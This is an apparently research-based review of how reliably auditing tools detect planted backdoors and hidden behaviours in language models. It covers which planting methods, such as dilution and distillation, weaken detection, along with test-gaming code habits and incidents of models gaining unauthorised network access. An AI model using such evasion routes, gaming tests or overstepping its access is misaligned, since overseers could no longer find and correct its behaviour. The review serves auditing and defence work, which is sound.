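Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed, but not the strength of the poisoning. They poisoned half of the training examples for every model they trained for the main test, and the resulting backdoors worked at least 96% of the time. One of two ready-made models they downloaded had a weaker backdoor, which worked 81% of the time, and the scanner found that one too. The test therefore measures detection only for strong backdoors. The scanner still missed five that worked almost every time, because it failed to isolate the trigger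 in the leaked text or to rank it among the ten best candidates. A higher expression rate would probably not have helped. These results don't show how the scanner would perform with 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones, where the model may memorise much less of the poison.

Detection also depended heavily on the kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner on 18 of their task-poisoned models, and it flagged none. Their median score was 0.14, slightly lower than the 0.17 of eight clean models. As a check, they also ran it on four models with an ordinary trigger phrase, the kind it was built to detect. It flagged two, with scores of 0.86 and 1.00, so the scanner was working, though it missed the other two.

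The memorisation step partly worked on the task-poisoned models, and fragments of the planted content appeared in the leaked text of all 18. But the scanner tests strings by adding them to a prompt, and no string triggers a behaviour that depends on the type of task. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), by contrast, the memorisation step found almost nothing. The planted trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's, and only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to it. That experiment used a single setting for choosing words, so it tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself.

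Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

### The ICML 2026 benchmark

A benchmark presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, comes closer to a graded test. The workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably recovers the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the benchmark, which includes roughly 800 backdoored models built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each configuration has a matched clean model, trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

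The benchmark varies the strength of the poisoning by setting the poisoned share of the training data to 1%, 5% or 10%, though most models are at 10%. Hughes and colleagues don't break down their detection results by share, so they don't report a detection curve, but the benchmark could be used to produce one.

The reported expression rates vary widely, and even the most successful backdoor of each type sometimes barely worked. For example, one that makes a model respond very negatively had an expression rate of 83% on the smallest base model but only 8% on the largest.

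The simplest method of finding triggers was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour the auditor was worried about. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates, so the test shows only whether an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it. An auditor could try every token in a vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

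The ranking works only if the trigger stands out from the other tokens. The median random token made one poisoned Llama model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label dangerous requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. The random tokens serve as a blank, giving the background rate that the trigger must exceed. A backdoor that works 60% of the time would be easy to find in a model where other tokens work 5% of the time, but this method could not find it in a model where they also work 60% of the time.

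Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor. A search that also measures how a token changes the model's reliance on the weights behind its refusals had a recovery rate of 42%, according to a summary of the work in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues).

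Hughes and colleagues note that an auditor could treat a model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. They also found that planting a backdoor shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points compared with the matched clean models. These side effects might well expose a clumsy attacker, but Hughes and colleagues consider the cheap fine-tuning used to plant these backdoors unrealistic, and a more careful method might cause neither.

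The models are public, so someone could still measure each one's expression rate, run a detector on that model and its matched clean model, and fit the missing curve. Fitting the weak end would require more models, because few of the 800 are at 1%.

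## Interpretability tools and auditing agents at equal and unequal strength

Interpretability tools read a model's activations, while Sun and colleagues' content search reads its answers. Training can change activations in ways that hardly show in the answers, so these tools may detect a behaviour much more easily in one model than in another with the same expression rate, depending on how researchers planted it.

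### A training topic that shows on unrelated text

Researchers usually make model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training data concerns one subject or habit. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this often leaves traces in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text.

They studied 33 model organisms built on seven base models. They ran each one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, alongside the model from which its fine-tuning had started. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged over all the texts:

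$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Both models process the same texts, so the average isolates a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text's topic.

Minder and colleagues interpret this shift in two main ways. A method called Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a word, and the model's predictions then show which words the shift resembles. Steering adds the shift to the model's activations while it answers everyday requests. For a model trained to favor cats, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned cats. Across the kinds of model organism, 20% to 80% of the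 top 20 words from Patchscope related to the training topic.

An auditing agent based on GPT-5 then received these results and tried to describe what each model had been trained to do. It could also send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original. Another model graded its description from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the model organisms. The best agent that could only chat with the models reached that score on 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

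For the 20 models trained on documents containing false facts, an agent can score 2 by naming only the general topic, such as baking cakes. The agent with activation differences scored 4 or more on 30% of the model organisms, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. The tool is therefore much better at revealing what the training data was about than what the model learned from it. A matched model fine-tuned on correct facts about cakes would probably produce many of the same words.

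The shift also looks like a side trace. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the original model's values. Three small models then became worse at predicting the documents they were fine-tuned on, but two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text. This looks like overfitting, since the shift helps predict the training documents but can hurt predictions of other text. The training documents are all about the same subject, so a model can reduce its errors on them by always leaning towards that subject.

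A behaviour that emerges from broad training might leave no such trace. Minder and colleagues found little or none after general chat training. But narrow training left a trace strong enough that the agent did about equally well when they compared the model organism with a version from before its chat training. An auditor therefore wouldn't need the model's immediate predecessor to find that trace.

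### Weakening the trace by dilution

If the trace comes from uniform training data, adding unrelated data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the same 40,000 documents about false facts and mixed in between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts, so the documents' share of the training examples ranged from 91% down to 33%.

Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. At a ratio of 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting, and at 1:2, steering revealed hardly more than ordinary answers did. But the models also learned the false facts less well. In a small Llama model, the trace disappeared at the lowest ratio and belief in the false facts dropped noticeably. In two other models, belief dropped less and the trace faded more gradually.

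These results don't show how much of the fall in detection came from the smaller side trace and how much from the weaker plant. Cutting the number of documents, without adding any web text, also shrank the trace and weakened the plant. To separate the two causes, a researcher needs diluted and undiluted models with the same delivered strength.

### Equal expression rates, unequal detection

Szablewski and colleagues built 61 such model organisms, covering the cake, Italian food and submarine habits, with expression rates matched within each habit. They planted each habit by training on demonstrations, documents or preferences (pairs of better and worse answers), and used each method with and without unrelated data. They also made an "integrated" version by altering part of the data from the base model's original preference training.

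Detection still varied greatly within each habit. The integrated models were usually among the hardest to detect with activation oracles and steering, but the ranking of the other training methods changed with the habit, the base model and the tool. For the submarine habit, switching to newly generated training data made the models harder to detect with both the logit lens and steering. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation is probably not just training noise. However, this was checked only on the cake models, which were hard to detect with most tools anyway.

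The largest effect came from distillation, in which a new "student" model learns by imitating the answers of a finished model organism, its "teacher". Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students whose base models differed from their teachers', and again matched the expression rates. Activation oracles revealed the habit 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers and 41.1% of the time in directly trained models with the same architecture. Among the students, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had been trained on demonstrations and 5.6% when it had been trained on preferences.

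Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to audit partly because their training data is stylistically unnatural. A student never trains on that data and learns the habit only as it appears in the teacher's normal answers. If they are right, much of the oracles' success on directly trained models came from detecting traces of that unnatural style rather than the habit itself.

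Diluting the training data 1:1 with unrelated data had no consistent effect on the oracles' accuracy. In eight comparisons of models trained with and without the unrelated data, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who found that a tenth as much unrelated data was enough to weaken the trace.

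The results disagree less than they appear to, because Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates, which removed the drop in uptake that came with dilution in the earlier experiment. If that drop caused most of the earlier fall in detection, dilution should have little effect on detection once strength is equal. Matching may also have made the trace stronger again, if the diluted models needed more intensive training to reach the same expression rate.

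The tools were different too. With the logit lens, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues used, the usable comparisons leaned moderately towards diluted models being harder targets. There were also only eight comparisons, and two decreases out of four changes are compatible with a true share of decreases anywhere from 7% to 93%. Dilution probably weakens some side traces, but a tester can't assume that a diluted model is a harder target, and the mixing ratio is a poor substitute for measured strength.

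Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that they matched strength within each habit but did not vary it. Habits with higher expression rates were easier to detect, but the habits also differ in content, so this is weak evidence about the effect of strength. Their experiment shows that expression rate alone doesn't determine detection, but not how much detection would change with the rate for a given habit. As a next step, they recommend planting the same habit in the same way at expression rates of 5%, 20% and 80%.

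### How training method affects AuditBench

The 56 models in AuditBench also differ in how Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours, but the behaviours were not matched for strength. To measure the strength of each model's behaviour, they generated 50 scenarios meant to bring it out and had a language model rate each response from 0 to 10. The strength is the share of responses that scored at least 5. All 56 models scored above the untrained Llama model. With 50 scenarios, a measured strength of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the scores can rank the models only roughly.

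Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each of 14 behaviours by combining two ways to plant a behaviour with two ways to train against confession. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. Its average success rate across tools was highest, at 51.3%, on models trained on synthetic documents with the simpler training against confession. It was lowest, at 22.2%, on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method, which also penalised the original confessions.

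Some of that gap could reflect differences in strength, but the models also differed in how much they disclosed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. The stronger method of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. A model trained on documents has learned descriptions of its own behaviour, and may repeat them when an auditor asks it to continue a piece of text.

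The success rates for several tools fit this explanation. The table shows how often the agent succeeded when it could use one tool besides chatting with the model. In the three best cases, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
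| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

On models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the best tool after the simpler training against confession, and in 82.6% after the stronger. Most of that tool's advantage disappeared on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method. In that group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even if all the runs were independent, such a difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, so there is no good evidence that any tool helped with these models.

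Tools that use the model's internals modestly raised the average success rate on the easiest group, from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on demonstrations with the simpler method, and slightly reduced success on both groups trained with the stronger method. A researcher who tested only the easiest group would have concluded that these tools generally help.

### The tool's limit and the agent's limit

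An agent can fail even though its tool has produced the right evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it means that an agent's success rate can't be read as the sensitivity of its tool. Let $E(s)$ be the chance that the tool's output contains enough evidence to identify a behaviour of strength $s$. If the agent draws the right conclusion from such evidence with probability $A$, and finds the behaviour by other means with probability $B$ when the evidence is missing, its detection curve is

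$$D(s) = E(s)\,A + \big(1-E(s)\big)\,B$$

Suppose the tool produces the evidence for half the models at an expression rate of 5% and for all of them at 20%, with $A$ at 60% and $B$ at 10%. The agent then finds 35% of the models at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one. Its detection rate can't exceed 60%, so it has no LoD95, even though the tool produces the evidence for every model at 20%. Better reasoning would raise that maximum, but planting stronger signals wouldn't.

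To estimate $E$ separately, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the agent and had a judge decide whether the output pointed to the true behaviour. This kind of test tends to overstate how useful the output would be to an auditor, because the judge knows the answer and recognising relevant evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. A low score means that a better agent probably won't make the tool useful, while a high score with a low success rate suggests that the agent is the problem.

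Szablewski and colleagues also set harder tests for some tools than for others. For activation oracles and steering, a language model that hadn't been told the habit had to identify it from the output. For the logit lens, they measured the total probability of words already known to relate to the habit. An auditor has no such list, so the logit lens scores are closer to $E$ and the oracle scores are closer to $D$.

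One reason for the gap in AuditBench is that agents neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never tried it. This technique reliably revealed some behaviours in models trained on documents when another model supplied the prompts, but agents that wrote their own prompts found those behaviours only about 15% of the time. When prefilling, agents often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

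Other tools misled the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But agents with summaries found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which agents then investigated.

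In some runs, the agent had the evidence but misread it. One planted behaviour makes a model write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. For this model, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this behaviour directly, but agents reported it as flattery.

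The same autoencoder tool worked much better when its features suggested an obvious question. One model trained on documents is sceptical of laws that regulate AI. Agents found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder had returned features about regulation and criticism of government. All these agents were based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and old model. A stronger agent would probably make better use of the same output, which would lower the tools' apparent detection limits without any change to the tools.

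### Activations that change before behaviour

Several studies of emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow task, varied the strength of the planted signal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after GPT-4o had trained on bad advice. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour of the fine-tuned models.

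They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that was incorrect. Misaligned answers to 44 unrelated test questions appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment on those questions.

Judged by expression rate, the models at 5% are blanks, so it's unclear whether the feature gave an early warning or a false alarm. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that the behavioural test may have been too weak. It describes a model trained on data with 10% insecure code that showed no misalignment on the standard questions but some when the prompt contained a cue related to coding. A model can therefore score zero on the standard questions and still have a behaviour with a narrow trigger.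 In a similar case from the OpenAI study, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the main test, but it was more deceptive than before on other tests, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

The feature may also respond to something less serious, such as a habit of giving bad health advice. Such a habit would be a real effect of the training data, but not the broad misalignment the test was meant to measure. The feature perfectly separated misaligned models from well-behaved ones, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had selected it by looking at models trained on similar data. An auditor who didn't know what behaviour to expect would have a harder task, although the feature still ranked among the 100 that rose most when the researchers searched using only the training data.

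Persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) provide another internal measure. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that separates responses with a trait from responses without it. An auditor tracks how far the model moves in that direction during fine-tuning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this and several related methods, and finds that none reports a series of doses measured in behaviour.

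Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) come close in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, because they measured behaviour repeatedly during training. They saved 13 versions of the model from each of 36 training runs and called a version dangerous if more than 6% of its responses were misaligned. A persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the others. Their own monitor, which uses seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0%.

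This monitor seldom gave an early warning. In four of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the rate of misaligned responses crossed 6%. It did so at the crossing in 16 runs and afterwards in four. But Nghiem and colleagues had trained it to predict that rate and set its alarm at a predicted 6%, so a perfect monitor would always have gone off at the crossing. The timing therefore doesn't contradict the OpenAI result that some activations change earlier.

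Signal strength clearly mattered near the threshold. A further test used models trained on either dangerous or harmless advice about extreme sports, with the same questions for both. The monitor missed six dangerous versions, all with misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%. The base model and training method also mattered. When training updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous versions. One form of the monitor missed every dangerous version of a larger Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration for that model. These differences look like matrix effects, and are far larger than the difference between the persona vector and the monitor on the original models.

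### Two detectors tested at low doses

Results at the lowest doses are less consistent. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) fine-tuned small language models on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. The CANARY detector compares a model's activations with those of its original version, filters the difference through a sparse autoencoder and measures what remains. On the main model, it separated contaminated from clean versions perfectly or nearly perfectly at every dose. A method that exaggerates the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs revealed no harm at doses below 7.5%.

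Parekh also gives a formula that puts the detection limit at about 0.3% for this model. The formula assumes that the average score rises in proportion to the harmful share. But the gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.28 standard deviations at a share of 1% and 3.67 at 20%, so increasing the share 20-fold hardly changed it. The score may already have levelled off at 1%, or it may respond to something that all the contaminated models had in common. It did not respond to harmless legal text or random tokens in the same proportions, which rules out the simplest side traces. Either way, the data don't support using a straight line to estimate the limit.

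Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested an adapted version of CANARY alongside their own detector, TRACE. TRACE examines only the change in the weights, $\Delta W$. It approximates this change as a mixture of $\mu_C$, the average change in models trained to comply with harmful requests, and $\mu_N$, the average change in models trained on refusals or ordinary tasks:

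$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

The score $s_H$ is close to 1 when the weight change resembles harmful training and close to 0 when it doesn't. The table gives the AUROC for separating models trained on some harmful data from models trained only on harmless data, averaged over four base models. The last column is based only on the size of the weight change.

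| Harmful share of training data | TRACE | CANARY | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.573 | 0.513 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.768 | 0.665 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.735 | 0.963 |

CANARY does better than the size of the change at low doses and worse at high doses, so a test at a single dose could have ranked either one first. TRACE does best at every dose, and its separation improves from moderate at 1% to almost perfect at 5%. TRACE did even better when the comparison models were trained on the same harmful requests with refusals as answers, with an AUROC of 0.843 at 1%, so its results aren't just a reaction to harmful topics.

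The poor results for CANARY don't refute Parekh's, because the conditions were very different. Bao and colleagues used larger models and only 100 training examples, so 1% of the data was a single harmful example, which the model processed about 16 times. However, the results show that a detection limit stated as a percentage of the training data may not hold in a new setting.

Bao and colleagues also found that the harmful share predicted the score better than the number of different harmful examples did. Souly and colleagues found instead that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Both results are compatible with the idea that what matters is the number of updates on harmful data. Bao and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so two models with the same harmful share processed harmful examples equally often, counting repeats, even if one had four times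 as many different examples.

TRACE is also one of the clearest cases of a sensitive tool missing a strong signal. Bao and colleagues planted backdoors that make a model produce toxic text after a trigger. With half of the examples poisoned, the backdoors worked at least 99.7% of the time. On models with 1% to 50% poisoned data, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232, which means backdoored models usually scored lower than clean ones. The AUROC rose to 0.721 after they added known backdoored models to TRACE's references. We can therefore infer almost nothing about TRACE's detection limit for backdoors from its low limit for harmful compliance.

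### Concepts that a sparse autoencoder lacks

A sparse autoencoder can also miss a strong signal because it has no feature for the relevant concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) tests what determines whether an autoencoder has a feature for a given concept. The study uses three autoencoders of different sizes, trained on the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It covers 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, the researchers took the five most active features, had Claude describe them, and asked a human rater whether any description specifically identified the concept.

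The chance that an autoencoder had a feature for a concept followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the concept's frequency in text like the training data. This is a detection curve with frequency in place of strength. Its midpoint was slightly below $1/F$, where $F$ is the number of features that are ever active. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million such features, so it had roughly an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. For the same chance with a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder would need about a billion such features.

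A model that promotes an obscure company could therefore have an expression rate of 90% and still activate no feature specific to that company. The autoencoder might show broader features, such as advertising or the company's industry, and a good auditor could follow those up. A missing feature also doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

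Even when a feature exists, it may not activate every time its concept appears. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then counted how many of these also activated it. They examined 1,347 features with clear meanings in an autoencoder for a small Gemma model. Most activated reliably, but 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly matched texts rarely caused the failures. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

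Low sensitivity predictably raises the detection limit. If a model shows a behaviour in a share $s$ of its answers and the relevant feature responds to a share $t$ of those, the auditor gets a signal in a share $st$ of all answers. When $s$ is 5%, an auditor using a perfectly sensitive feature ($t = 1$) would need 59 answers for a 95% chance of at least one signal. If $t$ were 20%, the auditor would need 299.

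A wider autoencoder doesn't necessarily solve both problems. It has features for rarer concepts, but Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get wider. They excluded 79% of the widest autoencoder's features, mostly because these were too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened texts, so the average over all its features could be quite different. Where the pattern holds, a wider autoencoder could make a rare planted topic detectable but increase the number of answers an auditor needs to detect a common one.

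## Stating a detection limit and reading an audit that found nothing

A tool can have a low detection limit for one kind of planted model and a high one for another, so a reported limit is of little use unless readers also know how the researchers planted the behaviour, how they measured its strength and what they let the auditor do.

### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tool | Version, settings, threshold, and the language model behind any agent |
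| Base model | Name and size of every model tested |
| Planted behaviour | What the model does, in which contexts, and whether it also had training against confession |
| Planting method | Kind and amount of training data, including any unrelated data |
| Strength | Measure, prompts, response length, grader, range, and number of models at each level |
| Clean models | How many, how the researchers trained them, and the false positive rate with its interval |
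| Auditor | Prior knowledge, access, time, and number of questions and guesses |
| Result | LoD50 and LoD95 with intervals, and the detection rate at the strongest level |

Szablewski and colleagues recommend that researchers report the expression rate as a minimum standard and match it across the models they compare. Researchers should also report the prompts, response length and grader, because changing any of them can change the measured rate.

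Here is a complete statement for the invented series of 120 planted and 60 clean models used in the worked fit:

> We tested version 2.1 of the tool on 120 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. We had trained them on demonstrations to recommend an invented saucepan brand in answers about cooking, but not to deny doing so. On new cooking prompts, with answers of up to 200 words, they named the brand in 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of answers (20 models at each level). We mixed in 60 clean models trained on the same conversations without the brand. The tool flagged three of these 60 (5%, 95% interval 1% to 14%), using a threshold we had already fixed on other clean models. It had access to the weights and one hour per model, but no information about the habit. The LoD50 was an expression rate of 5.4% (4.0% to 7.1%) and the LoD95 was 19% (11% to 32%). The tool flagged all 20 models at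 40%, but if it misses 3% of models with a strong planted habit, the LoD95 is about 24%.

A researcher could also describe the same experiment like this:

> Our tool detects hidden behaviour in language models with 95% accuracy.

The 95% figure is correct, since the tool found 19 of the 20 models at an expression rate of 20%. But the sentence omits the results at lower rates. The tool found only one of 20 models at 1% and three of 20 at 2%, which is little better than its false positive rate. Over all six levels it found 68 of 120, or 57%. Even at the 20% level, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 75% to nearly 100%.

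"Hidden behaviour" here means a single habit, planted in one way in one base model. The sentence also leaves out the false positive rate, and "accuracy" is ambiguous. The tool gave the right verdict on 69% of all 180 models, and the researcher could raise that figure just by adding more clean models.

If there is room for only one line, it could read: "LoD95 of 19% (11% to 32%) at 5% false positives, for a brand preference planted by demonstrations in one Llama model."

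### What a negative audit is worth

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have some hidden behaviour, and a tool detects it in 95% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. The tool misses five of the 100 and correctly passes 855 of the 900 clean models, so five of the 860 models that pass have the behaviour. Passing the audit therefore lowers the probability that a model has the behaviour from 10% to about 0.6%. If the tool detected only 30%, with the same false positive rate, it would miss 70, and 70 of the 925 models that pass would have the behaviour. Passing would then lower the probability only to about 7.6%.

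This is Bayes' rule. With $\pi$ as the probability of the behaviour before the audit (the prior), $D$ as the detection rate and $F$ as the false positive rate, the probability that the behaviour is present although the tool found nothing is

$$\Pr(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-D)}{\pi(1-D) + (1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

A negative audit lowers the probability that a behaviour is present from a prior probability of 10% to 5.5% if the behaviour is exactly at the tool's LoD50. The probability stays at 10% if the behaviour is so weak that the tool flags models planted with it no more often than clean ones.

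Readers will disagree about the prior, so it helps to report the ratio $(1-D)/(1-F)$ separately and let them multiply their own prior odds by it. The ratio is 0.05 for the better tool and 0.74 for the worse one. Finding nothing with the worse tool would lower a prior of 1% only to 0.7%.

Past experience can supply a prior, but that experience may come from the same audits. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, relies partly on the lack of warning signs from earlier models in use. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was a larger jump in capability. The argument also depends on the company's ability to notice such signs. If its methods can't detect a behaviour, the earlier models' apparently clean record is no reason for a low prior on that behaviour.

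A second negative audit is weaker evidence if the two tools tend to make the same errors. Suppose each tool detects 30% of cases. If their errors are independent, the first negative result lowers a 10% prior to 7.6%, and the second lowers it to 5.7%. If the second tool makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 7.6%.

### Averaging over plausible strengths

The calculation needs a detection rate, but that depends on the strength of a behaviour that the auditor hasn't found. One solution is to list the plausible strengths $s_i$, give each a weight $w_i$ for how likely it is if the behaviour exists, and average the detection curve:

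$$\bar D = \sum_i w_i\,D(s_i)$$

The hypothetical tool's fitted curve gives detection rates of 7%, 46% and 95% at expression rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. The table shows the result for three guesses about signal strength, assuming a 10% prior and a 5% false positive rate.

| Guess | Weight on 1% | Weight on 5% | Weight on 20% | Average detection rate | Probability after a negative audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
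| Mostly strong | 10% | 20% | 70% | 77% | 2.7% |
| Even | 33% | 33% | 33% | 49% | 5.6% |
| Mostly weak | 70% | 20% | 10% | 23% | 8.2% |

The last column varies threefold, even though the tool, audit and prior are the same in every row. Nobody has good data on how strong natural hidden behaviours tend to be, so I think an auditor should show several guesses instead of choosing one.

With the even guess, each of the three strengths starts with a probability of 3.3%. After a negative audit, the probability of a behaviour at 20% falls to 0.2%. The probability of one at 1% rises slightly, to 3.4%, because models with such weak behaviours nearly always pass the audit and so make up a slightly larger share of the models that pass than of all models.

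An auditor can state what the audit rules out instead of guessing how strong a behaviour might be. The invented tool needs a detection rate of about 91% to lower a 10% prior to 1%, and it reaches that rate at an expression rate of about 15%. The auditor could then report that a behaviour at least that strong is unlikely, and that the audit provides much less evidence about weaker ones. This limit may be good enough for a brand preference but probably not for sabotage.

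### From planted to natural behaviour

All these figures use detection rates measured on planted models, but auditors usually want to know about behaviour that nobody intended. There are good reasons to think planted behaviour is easier to find. If so, a measured limit is a best case for unintended behaviour.

The main caveat is that planting a behaviour tends to leave side traces, as Minder and colleagues found with narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these traces may make their AuditBench models easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerges more diffusely. One of their planted behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent limited to ordinary chat rarely found it. When the agent was able to make the model write the user's message, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages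 from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. With a natural behaviour, the model may have no such concentrated set of training examples to reproduce.

Szablewski and colleagues likewise expect habits that a model acquires earlier in training to be harder to detect. A more capable model may also be better at keeping a secret than the older models used in Anthropic's planted tests, such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

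The opposite argument is that natural misbehaviour may be broader than a planted habit, and therefore easier to find. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, which affects most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but also more likely to show up in an audit, because more inputs trigger it.

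An auditor who samples ordinary conversations may notice a natural fault that appears in a small share of responses in common contexts before noticing a strong planted habit that has a rare trigger.

Anthropic also points out that broad misalignment is more likely to appear during training, where the developer would penalise it, so any that survives is more likely to be careful or covert. It adds that a narrow fault may never have come up in training and could be quite blatant once an auditor finds the right context. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi objects that the context could simply be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. An audit could then miss a behaviour that is common in real use.

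Planted tests can also be harder than the real task. In the saboteur experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated agent would have caught all three saboteurs without human help.

The direction of the error therefore probably depends on the tool. For tools that read activations or weights, I would treat a limit measured on narrowly fine-tuned models as a best case, because the trace left by training helps them a lot. For tools that sample a model's answers, a natural behaviour could be easier or harder to find than a planted one, depending mostly on how often it appears in the situations the auditor tries.

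A real case shows how rare those situations can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. If each was a single transcript, a random sample of 2,100, roughly the number in the saboteur audit, would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

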